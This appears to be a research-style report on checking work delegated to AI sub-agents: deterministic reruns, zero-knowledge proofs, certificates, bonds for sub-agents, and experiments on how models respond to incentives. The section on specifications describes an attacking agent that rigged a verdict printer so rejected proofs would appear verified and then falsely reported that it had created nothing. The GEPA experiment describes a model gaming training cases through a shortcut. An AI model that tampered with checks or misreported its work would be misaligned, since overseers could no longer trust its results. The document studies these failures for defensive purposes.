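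All this assumes that honest workers get results that are identical to the last bit, but they often don't. Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions affects the total. A calculator that keeps three digits turns 100 + 0.4 into 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that usually run neural networks, split long sums into parts and calculate them in parallel. Different GPUs split the sums differently, so two honest workers could get different results and end up in a dispute that one of them has to lose.

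Verde's answer is RepOps, a library of operations that always add numbers in the same order. Keeping to this order leaves part of the chip idle. Arun and colleagues measured the extra time compared with the usual software:

| Model | GPU | Running the model | Training it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | A100 | 84% | 312% |
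| Llama, 1 billion parameters | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | A100 | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | A100 | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

Two workers that each take 58% longer use about 3.2 times the computing time of one ordinary run, and the worst case in the table uses about 9.5 times. These figures leave out the computing time needed to resolve disputes, and the experiments covered models on a single GPU with 32-bit numbers. Developers often spread large models over many GPUs and use numbers with fewer bits to save memory, but RepOps did not yet support either practice.

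### Fixing the hardware instead

Getting identical results takes much less extra computing time if everyone uses the same kind of chip. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) fixes the type of GPU, the software versions, the order of calculations and the seed of the random number generator that helps choose the model's words. The researchers ran a set of 1,000 prompts repeatedly on two machines with H100 GPUs. Across 10,000 runs, each prompt produced the same output every time, and running the model took only 1.8% longer. But when they compared an H100 with the older A100, none of the outputs matched exactly, although the model's internal scores differed by only about one ten-millionth. A checker therefore needs the same type of GPU as the worker.

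Like the Operator protocol, EigenAI uses bonds and a challenge window, but the worker encrypts the record it publishes. After a challenge, the members of a panel rerun the request inside protected hardware, which hides the data from the machine's owner, and vote on whether they got the same bytes. They rerun the whole request because a single answer from a model is short enough that they don't need to search for the disputed step.

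One honest rerun is enough to detect a false answer, but punishing the worker takes a vote. Alves and colleagues assume that honest members hold at least two thirds of the money behind the panel. Under their example rule, the worker keeps its bond only if two thirds of the panel confirm its result, so slightly more than a third could make an honest worker lose its bond. In refereed delegation, the referee instead relies on its own calculation of the disputed step.

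Hardware faults can also make an honest worker appear to be cheating. During testing, Alves and colleagues traced some mismatches to faulty memory and solved the problem by turning on error correction.

A bigger difficulty for delegation is that agents use outside tools. If a sub-agent reads a web page today and a checker reruns the job next week, the page may have changed. Alves and colleagues plan to add signed logs of calls to outside tools. Without them, a checker can reproduce a model's answer to a given prompt, but not a whole job that depended on changing information.

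### Cryptographic proof

A cryptographic proof removes the need for a second worker. The worker supplies a short piece of data showing that it ran an agreed program on an agreed input and got the stated output. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing private details, such as the parameters of a commercial model. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), anyone can check such a proof in milliseconds to seconds, but producing it takes a lot of computation.

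In February 2025, Arun and colleagues estimated that proving a computation takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as running it. For a network with 125 million parameters, they cited proving times of more than a minute for one pass through the model and about 15 minutes for one training step.

Proofs have since become faster to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388.3 seconds to prove one run of a Llama model with seven billion parameters, and that checking the proof took 2.36 seconds. *zkLLMPoT* (October 2026), which presents a system for proving that training was done correctly, reported proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with one to two billion parameters, on a text of 512 tokens (words or parts of words). Proving time rose from 15.7 seconds at 125 million parameters to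 130.6 seconds at 13 billion, so a model 104 times as large took 8.3 times as long.

A rough calculation shows how much longer the proofs take than running the models. A model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. For 13 billion parameters and 512 tokens, that makes about 13 trillion operations, which a chip that performs 100 trillion per second completes in 0.13 seconds. The proof takes about 1,000 times as long. For the smallest model, the same calculation gives a factor of about 12,000, so the gap is smaller for larger models.

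Agents make the problem worse because they read long texts. More than half of the proving time in *zkLLMPoT* went on the part of the calculation that deals with every pair of tokens in the text. Doubling the text's length roughly quadruples the size of this part, and 512 tokens is only about a page.

Methods that need less computation prove less about the result. The lightweight protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to a whole run in 5.8 milliseconds and takes 12.44 milliseconds to check. But the worker reveals only the values along one path through the network, so a single check covers a small part of the calculation. Arun and colleagues also describe methods that repeat only the stretches of training in which the model changed most. These methods lack rigorous guarantees, and researchers have found practical attacks on them.

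### Certificates

Sometimes a sub-agent can supply evidence about the answer itself. Suppose it reports that 8,633 is not a prime number and adds that 8,633 equals 89 × 97. One multiplication confirms the claim, however the sub-agent found the factors. The factors are a certificate, meaning evidence delivered with a result that lets a simple program confirm it.

Certifying that something doesn't exist is harder than certifying that it does. A security analyst may ask a solver, a program that searches for a way to satisfy a list of conditions, whether any attack on a system is possible. The analyst can inspect an attack if the solver finds one, but has nothing to inspect if the solver reports that there is none. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) requires the solver to justify a negative answer in small steps.

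Take two statements, x and y, and four conditions:

1. x or y is true.
2. x is true or y is false.
3. x is false or y is true.
4. x or y is false.

No combination meets all four conditions, and a certificate can show this in two steps. First, suppose x is false. Condition 1 then requires y to be true, which breaks condition 2, so x must be true. But then condition 3 requires y to be true, which breaks condition 4. Each step lists the conditions it uses, so the checking program doesn't have to search. The program can be small enough for a mathematical proof to show that it never accepts a false certificate.

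Philipp had AI agents write checking programs of this kind, together with the proofs that they work. He applied them to z3, a widely used solver, in the verification of 20 software packages, and they confirmed all 3,726 of its answers. Checking was practical but took nearly as long as the original verification (1,345 seconds compared with 1,405). Producing the evidence to be checked can add little time. Another solver, clingo, needed only about 16% more time to write its certificates.

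The effort was worthwhile because some existing tools had errors. Philipp found errors in five solvers, and three older proof checkers accepted false proofs. One of the checkers accepted a final step with no justification.

### The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

The history of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much work it can take to find a mistake. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that a prize announced in 1908 attracted 621 incorrect proofs in its first year. When Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, several mathematicians spent two months checking it before one of them found a serious gap, which took Wiles about a year to repair.

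In August 2026, before the run with 1,000 agents, dozens of Claude agents spent 11 days turning a version of Wiles's argument into a proof that Lean could check. They wrote about 13 million lines and proved more than 29,000 intermediate theorems. The coordinating software tracked which statements depended on which others. An agent could split a statement into smaller ones for other agents to prove separately. This resembles the rule of splitting a task until someone can check every piece, with the advantage that Lean also checks whether the pieces together prove the original statement.

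Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the coordinating software and then built them as a single project. They didn't rely on that software's "Proved" mark because it had checked each piece separately. One outside tool confirmed that the agents had proved the intended statement, and a second, independently written checker accepted the whole proof. A complete build takes almost six hours on 96 processor cores, but it doesn't require anyone to understand the mathematics. Martin reports that the later run with 1,000 agents produced a proof one-seventh as long.

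People wrote only one line of Lean code, the statement of the theorem. The agents wrote the intermediate statements, and some of these were false. One false statement passed a review because the reviewing agent had reasoned through a case instead of computing it, and another agent then found a counterexample. These mistakes wasted time but couldn't lead to a false theorem, since Lean would not accept a proof of a false statement. Only a mistake in the final statement could have gone undetected, and the team compared that statement with the one in Mathlib, the standard library of Lean mathematics.

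### When the specification is the weak point

With a certificate, exposing an error costs almost nothing. Suppose a program can check the migration for 5 cents instead of $5. If one job in a hundred is faulty, the falsification condition requires a bond of more than $5 instead of more than $500. The lead agent may not need a bond at all, because it can run the program before it pays. A sub-agent that skips the hard records fails the check and loses its $50 fee, so the lead agent doesn't need to attract challengers or appoint a judge.

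For the migration, the sub-agent's diff can serve as the certificate. A checking program applies each named rule to the old record, compares the result with the new record and confirms that the diff covers every record. Someone has to write this program, but the lead agent can reuse it for other migrations under the same rules.

However, the program checks only the conditions it contains, so it won't catch a mistake in the conditions themselves. Philipp gives the example of a checker whose specification requires it never to accept a false proof. A checker that secretly rejects some valid proofs would meet this specification, and so would one that copies its input to an outsider. Similarly, a migration can meet every condition about the records while the sub-agent keeps a copy of the customers' data.

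A certificate can also prove the wrong thing. A solver called Sundance ignored commands that withdrew earlier conditions and produced a valid proof that the conditions contradicted each other, although the user had already withdrawn one of them. The checking program therefore has to read the original problem itself. Likewise, the lead agent should check against its own backup of the old data, because a sub-agent could delete the hard records from the copy it returns.

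Reviewing a specification is hard even for specialists. One of Philipp's specifications failed four of its six independent reviews, although the automated validator had reported complete success every time. One reviewer built a false proof that passed every check. All the agents used models from the same family, so they may also have missed some of the same errors.

The programs around a checker can also be a weakness. When Philipp tested his system with attacks, the checkers rejected every false certificate, but the surrounding safeguards had six gaps. For example, agents could change a protected specification with simple text commands, and tests that checked nothing counted as passed. One attacking agent altered the function that prints the verdict so that a hidden setting could make a rejected proof appear verified, then stated in its final report that it had created nothing.

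### A faithful run and a good answer

The methods differ in what they establish as well as in what they cost.

| Method | Cost | Main assumptions | What it confirms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the work | A second run | The repeat is honest, and there is only one correct output | The computation ran as agreed |
| Refereed delegation | At least two runs, plus a small referee's task if they differ | At least one worker is honest, and results are repeatable | The computation ran as agreed |
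| Rerunning on fixed hardware, as in EigenAI | About 2% extra, plus reruns after a challenge | Everyone uses the same type of GPU, and two thirds of the panel's stake is honest | The model gave this output for this input |
| Cryptographic proof | Roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times the computation | The cryptography is sound, and the proof covers the right program and input | The computation ran as agreed |
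| Certificate | Writing a checker once, then usually little per job | The conditions and the checker are right | The answer meets the conditions |

Suppose the lead agent tells its sub-agent to run a particular language model with a particular prompt, and the model drops the hard records. The new data set would be incomplete even though the sub-agent did exactly what it agreed to do. Repeating the run would not reveal the problem, because a second honest worker would drop the same records and a panel would reproduce the output byte for byte. A cryptographic proof of the run would also be valid.

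Confirming the run is useful when the delegator is paying for the computation itself. For example, a customer who pays for a large model wants to know that the provider didn't secretly use a smaller one. Confirming the run also shows that the answer is correct if the program is known to give correct answers, as with a tested conversion program.

A certificate is the best choice for the migration because it applies directly to the answer, regardless of how the answer was produced. It confirms that the answer is good only to the extent that the conditions capture what the delegator wants. Such conditions are easy to write for a theorem and possible to write for customer records, but nobody can write them for the recommendation in a business plan. That recommendation needs other methods, such as having AI systems debate it before a judge.

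## Setting the size of the bond

A lead agent may not need a bond if, before it pays, it can run a checking program that takes little compute. A lead agent that accepts results by default and relies on strangers to look for errors has to decide how much money the sub-agent should put at risk. A small bond can leave cheating profitable. Some sub-agents can't afford a large bond, and honest ones that post it lose money when checkers and judges make mistakes.

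### Two separate conditions

The falsification condition, B > F / P_e, covers only the challenger, who compares the cost of a check with the average reward.

The sub-agent faces a different calculation. Let G be the amount it saves by cheating, and let q be the probability that somebody finds the error, proves it and takes the bond. Cheating then costs the sub-agent q × B on average. If it weighs expected gains and losses, as the theory assumes, it will do honest work only when

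qB > G

The saving G doesn't appear in the falsification condition, and the cost of a challenge doesn't appear in this one, so one condition can hold while the other fails.

Suppose the migration carries a $150 bond and 5% of such jobs contain an error. With a $5 check, the falsification condition requires a bond of more than $100. The $150 bond is enough, and a checker earns an average of $2.50 per job. Now suppose a sub-agent that skips the hard records also has a 5% chance of losing its bond. Its expected loss is $7.50, but it saves $30, so skipping leaves it $22.50 better off. The bond would have to exceed $600 to make honest work pay better.

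Shi and Joo use the same symbol, P_e, for the chance of an error and the chance of a challenge, which obscures the difference. Cheating is unprofitable only if the sub-agent's expected loss exceeds the $30 it saves by cheating. Shi and Joo observe that the expected loss is larger than the cost of a challenge and conclude that the sub-agent has no reason to cheat, but a loss larger than the challenger's $5 could still be less than $30.

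Part of the argument holds. If checking is profitable, somebody should check every job, which would push q close to 1, and a bond of just over $30 would then be enough. But this requires plenty of capable checkers, and checkers' profit disappears as cheating becomes rare. The stronger claim that honesty is strictly dominant is false. If nobody checks, skipping earns the sub-agent $30 however large the bond is.

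A bond can also be large enough to deter skipping but too small to make checking profitable. With q at 30%, a $110 bond makes skipping unprofitable. If sub-agents respond by behaving well and only 1% of jobs still contain errors, a $5 check pays only when the bond exceeds $500. A lead agent that relies on outside challengers therefore has to meet both conditions.

The required bond also depends on whether the sub-agent keeps its gain after a successful challenge. A sub-agent that skipped the hard records has saved $30, which it keeps even if it loses the bond. If the contract also forces it to finish the job, it gains only when nobody catches it, and the condition becomes qB > (1 − q)G. With q at 50%, the bond must then exceed $30 instead of $60. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a design for exposing false reports in supply chains, covers both cases and recommends the larger bond unless the system recovers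 the gain. Alves and colleagues mix the two cases in their account of EigenAI. Their formula assumes that a cheat loses its gain, but the break-even point in their diagram fits a cheat that keeps it. For a $30 gain and a $150 penalty, the break-even detection rate is about 17% under the formula and 20% under the diagram.

The challenger may also receive less than the whole bond. In EigenAI, the challenger gets one share, the judges get another, and the system may destroy the rest. If the challenger's share were half, the $150 bond would pay $75, and a 5% chance of $75 is worth $3.75, which is less than the $5 cost of checking. Still, there is a good reason to hold some of the money back: if challengers received everything, a sub-agent that saw a challenge coming could challenge itself first under another name and get its whole bond back.

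### Larger penalties or more checks

The idea that large penalties can replace frequent checks comes from the economics of crime. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968) assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. If offenders are indifferent to risk, they respond only to the chance of conviction multiplied by the size of the punishment. Halving the chance and doubling the punishment then leaves the number of offences unchanged but saves money on police and courts. Taken to its limit, this reasoning leads to a tiny chance of an enormous punishment.

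Suppose the lead agent pays for $5 checks on a random share of migrations, and each check finds any fault. The trade-off then looks like this:

| Share of jobs checked | Average cost of checking per job | Bond must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| All | $5.00 | $30 |
| 30% | $1.50 | $100 |
| 10% | $0.50 | $300 |
| 1% | $0.05 | $3,000 |

Employers rarely choose an arrangement like the one in the last row, even though it looks favorable to the lead agent. In *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989) ask why firms spend so much on watching their staff when under simple theory they should monitor little and punish harshly. The explanations they find most plausible are that the law restricts penalty clauses in contracts and that harsh punishment damages morale. The legal restrictions could matter for bonds too, at least where a court can reach the parties.

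Becker also mentions that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very severe. A panel might likewise hesitate to take $3,000 from a sub-agent over a $50 job. Raising the bond would then lower q, and could even lower the expected penalty.

The lead agent also has to estimate q, which varies with the kind of cheating. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of AI agents, uses separate detection rates for different attacks and levels of checking. For one level, its low and high estimates are 33% and 67%. At those rates, the migration would require bonds of about $91 and $45. If the lead agent trusted the high estimate and asked for $50 when the low one was right, cheating would save a sub-agent $30 and lose it only $16.50 on average.

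The sub-agent's saving is often just as uncertain, but the lead agent knows its own possible loss. The standard rule for this situation, explained in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005), sets the fine at the harm divided by the probability of detection. With a $400 loss and a 30% chance of detection, the bond would be about $1,333, and a sub-agent would cheat only if it saved more than the lead agent lost. The rule needs no estimate of G, but here it produces a bond more than 13 times the necessary amount.

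### Penalties for correct work

An honest sub-agent can lose its bond if a checking program has a fault or a judge misreads the conditions. Let w be the probability that this happens to correct work. Honest work now costs wB on average, and cheating costs qB, so only the difference between them discourages cheating:

(q − w)B > G

Polinsky and Shavell derive the same result for courts, crediting the economist Ivan Png. Mistaken acquittals weaken deterrence by lowering the expected penalty for breaking the law, and mistaken convictions also weaken it because they raise the expected penalty for obeying the law, which narrows the difference between the two penalties.

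With q at 30% and w at 2%, the migration bond has to exceed $30 / 0.28, or about $107. The cost to honest sub-agents rises quickly as mistakes become more common:

| Chance that correct work loses the bond | Bond must exceed | Honest sub-agent's average loss per job |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | $0 |
| 2% | $107 | $2.14 |
| 10% | $150 | $15 |
| 20% | $300 | $60 |
| 30% or more | No bond is large enough | – |

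At 20%, the expected loss is larger than the $50 fee. At 30%, honest and dishonest sub-agents lose their bonds equally often, so no penalty can favour honesty.

Becker's trade-off doesn't help here. If the lead agent orders a tenth as many checks, q falls to 3% and w to 0.2%, and the bond must exceed $1,071. The honest sub-agent still loses $2.14 per job on average, but it now loses $1,071 about once in 500 jobs instead of $107 about once in 50, which could bankrupt a small operator. Polinsky and Shavell note that smaller fines and more checks are usually better when people dislike risk. Wrongful convictions strengthen the case for that approach, because the people who obey a rule often far outnumber those who break it.

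A large bond can also drive away honest sub-agents while skilled cheats stay. Suppose the full migration costs a sub-agent $45, so honest work earns it $5. With w at 2%, any bond above $250 turns that profit into an expected loss. A sub-agent that skips the hard records earns $35 before penalties. If it hides its shortcuts so well that q is only 5%, it still expects to make $22.50 with a $250 bond, so a slightly larger bond would not deter it. To deter such cheats, the lead agent would need a bond of more than $1,000 and would have to pay honest sub-agents at least $15 extra to accept it.

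How common such mistakes are depends on the check. Checking a language model's work by repeating it is especially risky unless the runs are exactly reproducible. For models whose answers vary, *AGNT2* (2026), a design for an agent payment network, relies mainly on reputation to discourage false answers.

*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an audit for catching providers that misreport how many tokens they should charge for. The audit is designed to keep the chance of accusing an honest provider to at most 5%, and in simulations it accused none. That cap alone would be too high for the migration. If w were 5%, the bond would have to exceed $120, and an honest sub-agent would lose an average of $6 per job, more than its profit.

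Judges and auditors who put up money face similar risks. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) simulates auditors who pay a penalty when they disagree with their committee's final verdict. With the penalty setting at 1.5, auditors who were right only 65% of the time could still make money over 600 rounds. The researchers chose a setting of 2 and warned that too high a penalty would lead honest auditors to avoid difficult cases. A sub-agent could similarly turn down data sets with many unusual records, where the lead agent most needs careful work.

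Rewards can offset the risk that honest auditors are penalized for mistakes. In an example from *TRUST* (2025), a system for auditing AI reasoning, an honest auditor is wrong 30% of the time. It earns 6 units for a correct vote and has at most a 50% chance of losing 8 units for a wrong one, so it gains an average of 3 units per vote. An auditor that always votes wrong loses an average of 4 units per vote.

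Preventing wrongful penalties costs the lead agent less than paying for them. If it sets clear conditions and tests its checking program on correct work, it can require a smaller bond, and honest sub-agents will want a smaller extra fee.

### Locked money and poor workers

A sub-agent can't use its bond for anything else until the challenge window closes. For one migration, locking up $107 for a week at 7% a year costs 14 cents in lost interest. Locking up $3,000 instead would cost about $4, which is most of the $5 profit.

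*Tempting the Agent* (2026), a study of reputation in markets where agents can change their identity, finds that raising the bond can make cheating more attractive once the cost of locking up the money exceeds the fee for honest work. For the migration, that would take a bond of about $37,000, though a very long challenge window or expensive borrowing would lower the figure.

The limit on how many jobs a sub-agent can take is probably more serious. A sub-agent with $1,000 can post only nine bonds of $107 at a time. If the challenge window lasts a week, the sub-agent can do only nine migrations a week, even if each takes an hour. A shorter window would free the money sooner but give challengers less time to find errors.

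A sub-agent with less than $107 can't take the job. The lead agent might let it start without a bond and demand the money after a successful challenge, but a debt discourages cheating only if the debtor can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. Similarly, a sub-agent with $40 has only $40 to lose. With q at 30% and w at 2%, cheating raises its expected loss by $11.20 but saves it $30.

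Requiring the money in advance solves that problem by excluding sub-agents that can't pay, including good ones. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) studies this trade-off for activities that can harm others. A minimum asset requirement keeps out people who would take too little care, but also some whose participation would do more good than harm. In Shavell's model, the best minimum is therefore lower than the possible harm. For the migration, this is another argument against requiring a bond that covers the whole $400 loss.

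There are several ways to put more at stake without asking the sub-agent for more cash:

- **The fee.** *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests holding payment in escrow until someone has verified the work. If a cheat forfeits its $50 fee, it needs only $57 of its own money to have $107 at stake. The fee alone would be enough only if q exceeded w by more than 60 percentage points.
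- **Computing resources.** The same proposal lets agents deposit processor time or credits for running AI models. An agent may have these even if it has little cash.
- **The owner's assets.** *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) would tie every agent to the verified legal identity of its owner. A penalty could then reach the owner's money, although anonymous strangers could no longer take part. It would also require a bond before an agent accepts a high-consequence task.
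- **Insurance.** An insurer could put up the bond in return for a premium. Shavell finds that this improves care if insurers can see how careful their customers are and charge accordingly. If they can't, insurance can weaken the incentive, because the insurer pays for the customer's mistakes.

Shi and Joo would leave the amount to the market. The delegator could set the bond, or sub-agents could compete by offering larger ones. A larger offer is some evidence of honesty, because an honest sub-agent can more easily afford it. If q is 30% and w is 2%, each extra dollar of bond costs a cheat 30 cents on average and an honest sub-agent 2 cents. But a rich sub-agent can outbid a better one that has less money. Bidding also doesn't guarantee that the winning bond will exceed G / (q − w), because the lead agent may not know any of those three numbers.

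### Many jobs under one bond

Some services use the same bond for thousands of jobs and take only part of it after each proven error. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) shows that a bond that is large enough for one job can be too small for a long series. The paper studies restaking, in which money that already helps secure the Ethereum blockchain also serves as a bond for other services. In the case it considers, the provider agrees to run one language model and can save money by secretly running a cheaper one.

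The same problem can arise with migrations. Suppose a sub-agent does one every day under a single $1,000 bond. Each migration has a 30% chance of being checked, and each proven fault costs the sub-agent 10% of the remaining bond. Skipping saves it $30 a day, which on the first day equals the expected penalty of 0.3 × 0.1 × $1,000 = $30. After one penalty, the bond is $900 and the expected penalty is $27. After five, the bond is about $590 and the expected penalty is less than $18, but skipping still saves $30.

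In the general model, c is the chance of a check, α is the fraction of the bond lost for a proven error, S₀ is the initial bond, and Δ is the saving per round (one day). For a single round, the condition is cαS₀ ≥ Δ. To extend this to multiple rounds, Shang and colleagues use a discount factor δ, which is roughly the probability that the provider will still be doing business with the service in the next round.

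A provider that always cheats saves Δ in every round, which adds up to Δ / (1 − δ). Its expected penalty starts at cαS₀ but shrinks by a factor of 1 − cα each round, so the penalties add up to cαS₀ / (1 − δ(1 − cα)). Cheating is unprofitable in the long run only if the second total is at least as large as the first, which means

cαS₀ ≥ Δ × (1 + δcα / (1 − δ))

If δ is 0.95, the sub-agent in the migration example saves a total of $600 and pays expected penalties of about $382. The bond would have to be $1,570 instead of $1,000.

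With Shang and colleagues' example values (c = 1%, α = 20% and δ = 0.95), the multiplier is about 1.038, so the provider needs a bond about 3.8% larger. The multiplier grows when penalties use up the bond faster or providers stay longer. It reaches 2.9 if cα is 0.10 with δ still at 0.95, and it increases without limit as δ approaches 1.

Shang and colleagues estimate how much providers could gain by cheating on three existing designs that pass the one-round test. The extra profit, as a share of honest income, is 5.4% to 8.2% for EigenAI, 2.6% to 3.9% for VeriLLM and 1.5% to 2.5% for Sertn AVS. They give these figures for δ = 0.95, but at that value their formula yields at most 1.5% for EigenAI. The published range fits a δ of about 0.995, which matches their lowest estimate of the share of providers that leave each day (0.5%). At 0.995, the multiplier for EigenAI is about 1.4.

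The estimates also assume that each bond only just passes the one-round test. Elsewhere, Shang and colleagues put actual bonds at 1,000 to 10,000 times the reward for one query. With EigenAI's values, the expected penalty would be at least twice the reward, while cheating saves at most 40% of the reward, so bonds of that size easily pass the long-run test. The result is therefore a reason not to set a bond close to the minimum, but only weak evidence that cheating on these services pays today.

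Taking the whole bond after the first proven error closes the gap, because a cheating provider also loses its future income. In the simulations, this rule turned every form of cheating into a loss of 84% to 87%. But an honest provider would lose everything after one false alarm, so services usually take only part of the bond. For the migrations, the lead agent can more simply require a full bond for each new job. The expected penalty then stays the same, and the one-round condition is enough. The Operator protocol already does this by locking a bond for each task.

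For services that need one lasting bond, Shang and colleagues propose a remedy with three parts:

- **More checks after suspicious behaviour.** The service watches for changes in a provider's outputs and response times, and for disagreement with other providers. It raises the chance of a check when these signals look unusual.
- **Larger penalties for a bad record.** In their suggested settings, an error costs 20% of the bond at first and up to 50% for a provider with a proven history of cheating.
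- **Delayed withdrawal.** The bond becomes safe from penalties only gradually, over 200 rounds after the provider asks to leave, so it can't cheat and immediately withdraw the money.

They first tested this remedy with deliberately weak starting penalties of 10%. Cheating at the most profitable steady rate earned 6.2% extra, compared with 13.6% under an ordinary design, and cheating and then leaving earned 9.3% instead of 13.5%. With a 30% starting penalty, steady cheating no longer earned anything extra, and cheating and then leaving lost 8.8%.

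The guarantee covers only providers that cheat at a steady rate, although the simulations included other patterns. It also depends on cheating changing the warning signals. In tests with nine pairs of open models, these signals grew stronger as the provider used the cheaper model more often. If the cheaper model produced the same signals as the model it replaced, only the basic random checks would remain. Because a cheating provider could return under a new name, the service treats every newcomer with some suspicion, which exposes honest newcomers to larger penalties until they have passed enough checks.

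## How AI agents respond to penalties and to the cost of checking

The bond calculations assume that a sub-agent weighs what it saves by cheating against what it expects to lose. But a language model has no money of its own. When a judge takes a $107 bond, a person or company loses the money, and the sub-agent's behaviour changes only if that loss affects the sub-agent in some way.

### Who bears the loss

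The company that runs the sub-agent usually posts the bond. The model that skipped the hard records may never be told of the penalty, but the company is, and it can switch to a better model, rewrite the instructions or test the work before delivery. A bond can therefore improve the work even if the model does not respond to money, but the improvement comes late and depends on the company finding out what went wrong.

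The company can also pass the loss on to the model by stating the bond in the prompt, or by lowering the model's reward in training whenever a customer proves a fault.

The bond has no effect if the lead agent and the sub-agent have the same owner, because moving $107 from one agent's account to the other's leaves the owner with the same amount of money. The owner can instead have the lead agent reject faulty work and order a rerun, which takes more computing time. Rejecting the work protects the result, but it can improve the sub-agent's next attempt only if the rejection enters the agent's memory or training. The owner can also give future jobs to another model, which works even if the prospect of losing jobs doesn't change the first model's behavior.

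Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, sets three conditions for a real incentive: the owner controls it and the agent can observe it, it depends on verified results, and it changes the agent's options or payoffs. An empty threat in a prompt does not meet these conditions. In 240 runs with two language models and 60 tasks, persuasive wording made no detectable difference to success (p = 0.62). A policy that adjusted the agent's computing resources raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. At that ratio, the extra resources lower the cost per success only if the cheaper setting succeeds less than about 21% of the time (1 / 4.8).

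This experiment shows what an agent can do with more computing, but not that it tries harder to get more. Su studied the loss of future work only in a simulation, where the program specified how the agent would respond.

### Paying to warn another agent

Checking also takes resources, and it often benefits someone other than the checker. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested whether models would check anyway. In the game, two agents each choose from several options with known values. One of each agent's options is secretly unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. To do so, the other agent pays a fee, k, and gives up the chance to earn 0.35 points on a question of its own. It can then post a warning before both agents choose. The team succeeds only if both choose their best safe option.

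For the main test of incentives, a script played the partner. It always did its part, so the team succeeded exactly when the tested model checked. Success was worth 1 point in total, and the model received a share α of it. Checking therefore earned the model α − k, compared with 0.35 for answering its own question. A model that cares only about its own points should check when

α > 0.35 + k

With a fee of 0.10, the model breaks even on checking when its share is 0.45. At a share of 0.40, it loses 0.05 points by checking, although the check produces 1 point for the pair and uses only 0.45.

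Each model made 3,015 decisions across 67 combinations of fee and share. The table shows how often the models checked when the share was 0.05 below the boundary, on it, and 0.05 above it. It also shows how often they checked across all cases where checking meant a private loss.

| Model | Just below | On the boundary | Just above | All cases with a private loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 68.9% | 100% | 0% |
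| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% | 46.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 66.9% | 79.3% | 99.3% | 70.2% |
| Fable 5 | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 97.9% |

At each of nine fees, Malenfant estimated the share at which each model would check half the time and compared it with the predicted boundary. The mean absolute error was 0.013 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.024 for Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Claude Opus 4.8. These errors mostly reflect whether the models checked when both choices had the same payoff. With shares in steps of 0.05, a model that always chose the higher payoff but never checked in a tie would have an error of 0.025.

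Muse Spark and Fable checked more than half the time in every combination, so there was no boundary to measure for them. Both understood the payoffs, since they correctly answered every question about which choice earned more points. Fable typically acknowledged that it would lose points and then put the other agent's safety first. Opus sometimes did the same, and did so more often when the loss was larger, so a bigger penalty for checking would not have discouraged it as the theory predicts.

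The close match for Sol and Nemotron is less impressive because the models only had to follow an instruction. The prompt showed the payoff of each choice and told the model to maximise its own payoff. The task would be harder in a market, where the models would have to estimate for themselves the chance of being caught.

Behaviour also changed when models played the full game without the scripted partner. At a fee of 0.10, Fable checked only 26.7% of the time, and its teams never succeeded at any fee. Sol checked 98.9% of the time at a fee of 0.15, 70.0% at 0.30 and 4.4% at 0.40.

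With equal shares and a fee of 0.10, each agent earns 0.55 if both check and 0.35 if neither does, while an agent that checks alone ends up losing 0.10. Both checking and neither checking are Nash equilibria, and an agent should check only if it is more than 90% sure that its partner will. So even if honest work is an equilibrium in Shi and Joo's protocol, as they argue, agents may settle on a worse one. Above a fee of 0.15, each agent would gain by leaving the checking to the other, yet Sol mostly kept checking until the fee reached about 0.30, above which checking no longer benefits the pair as a whole. Pure self-interest therefore doesn't explain Sol's choices in the full game, although it does explain them in the scripted test.

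Some models checked less often in larger teams. Opus checked 90% of the time in teams of two and 14.7% in teams of ten. Sol still checked 96% of the time in teams of ten, but only 68.9% of those teams succeeded, because a single mistake made the whole team fail.

### Rewarding only the result

An owner who can't use a bond might train agents on whether the team succeeds. Malenfant tried this with GEPA, a method in which a model reviews its scored attempts and rewrites its own instructions while its parameters stay the same. With Muse Spark, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the rate of checking fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

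The model had found a shortcut in the training cases, where the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one. Its new instructions were to avoid that option and take the one with the next-highest value. When Malenfant made the unsafe option independent of the visible values, success dropped to 12.5%. When the lowest-valued option was always the unsafe one, it dropped to zero. With its original instructions, Muse Spark succeeded 89.1% and 100% of the time in these two versions, respectively.

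The same thing could happen with migrations. If an owner rewards a checker for correct verdicts, and every faulty migration so far came from one sub-agent, the checker could learn to reject that sub-agent's work without opening the data. It would then miss the first faulty migration from another sub-agent.

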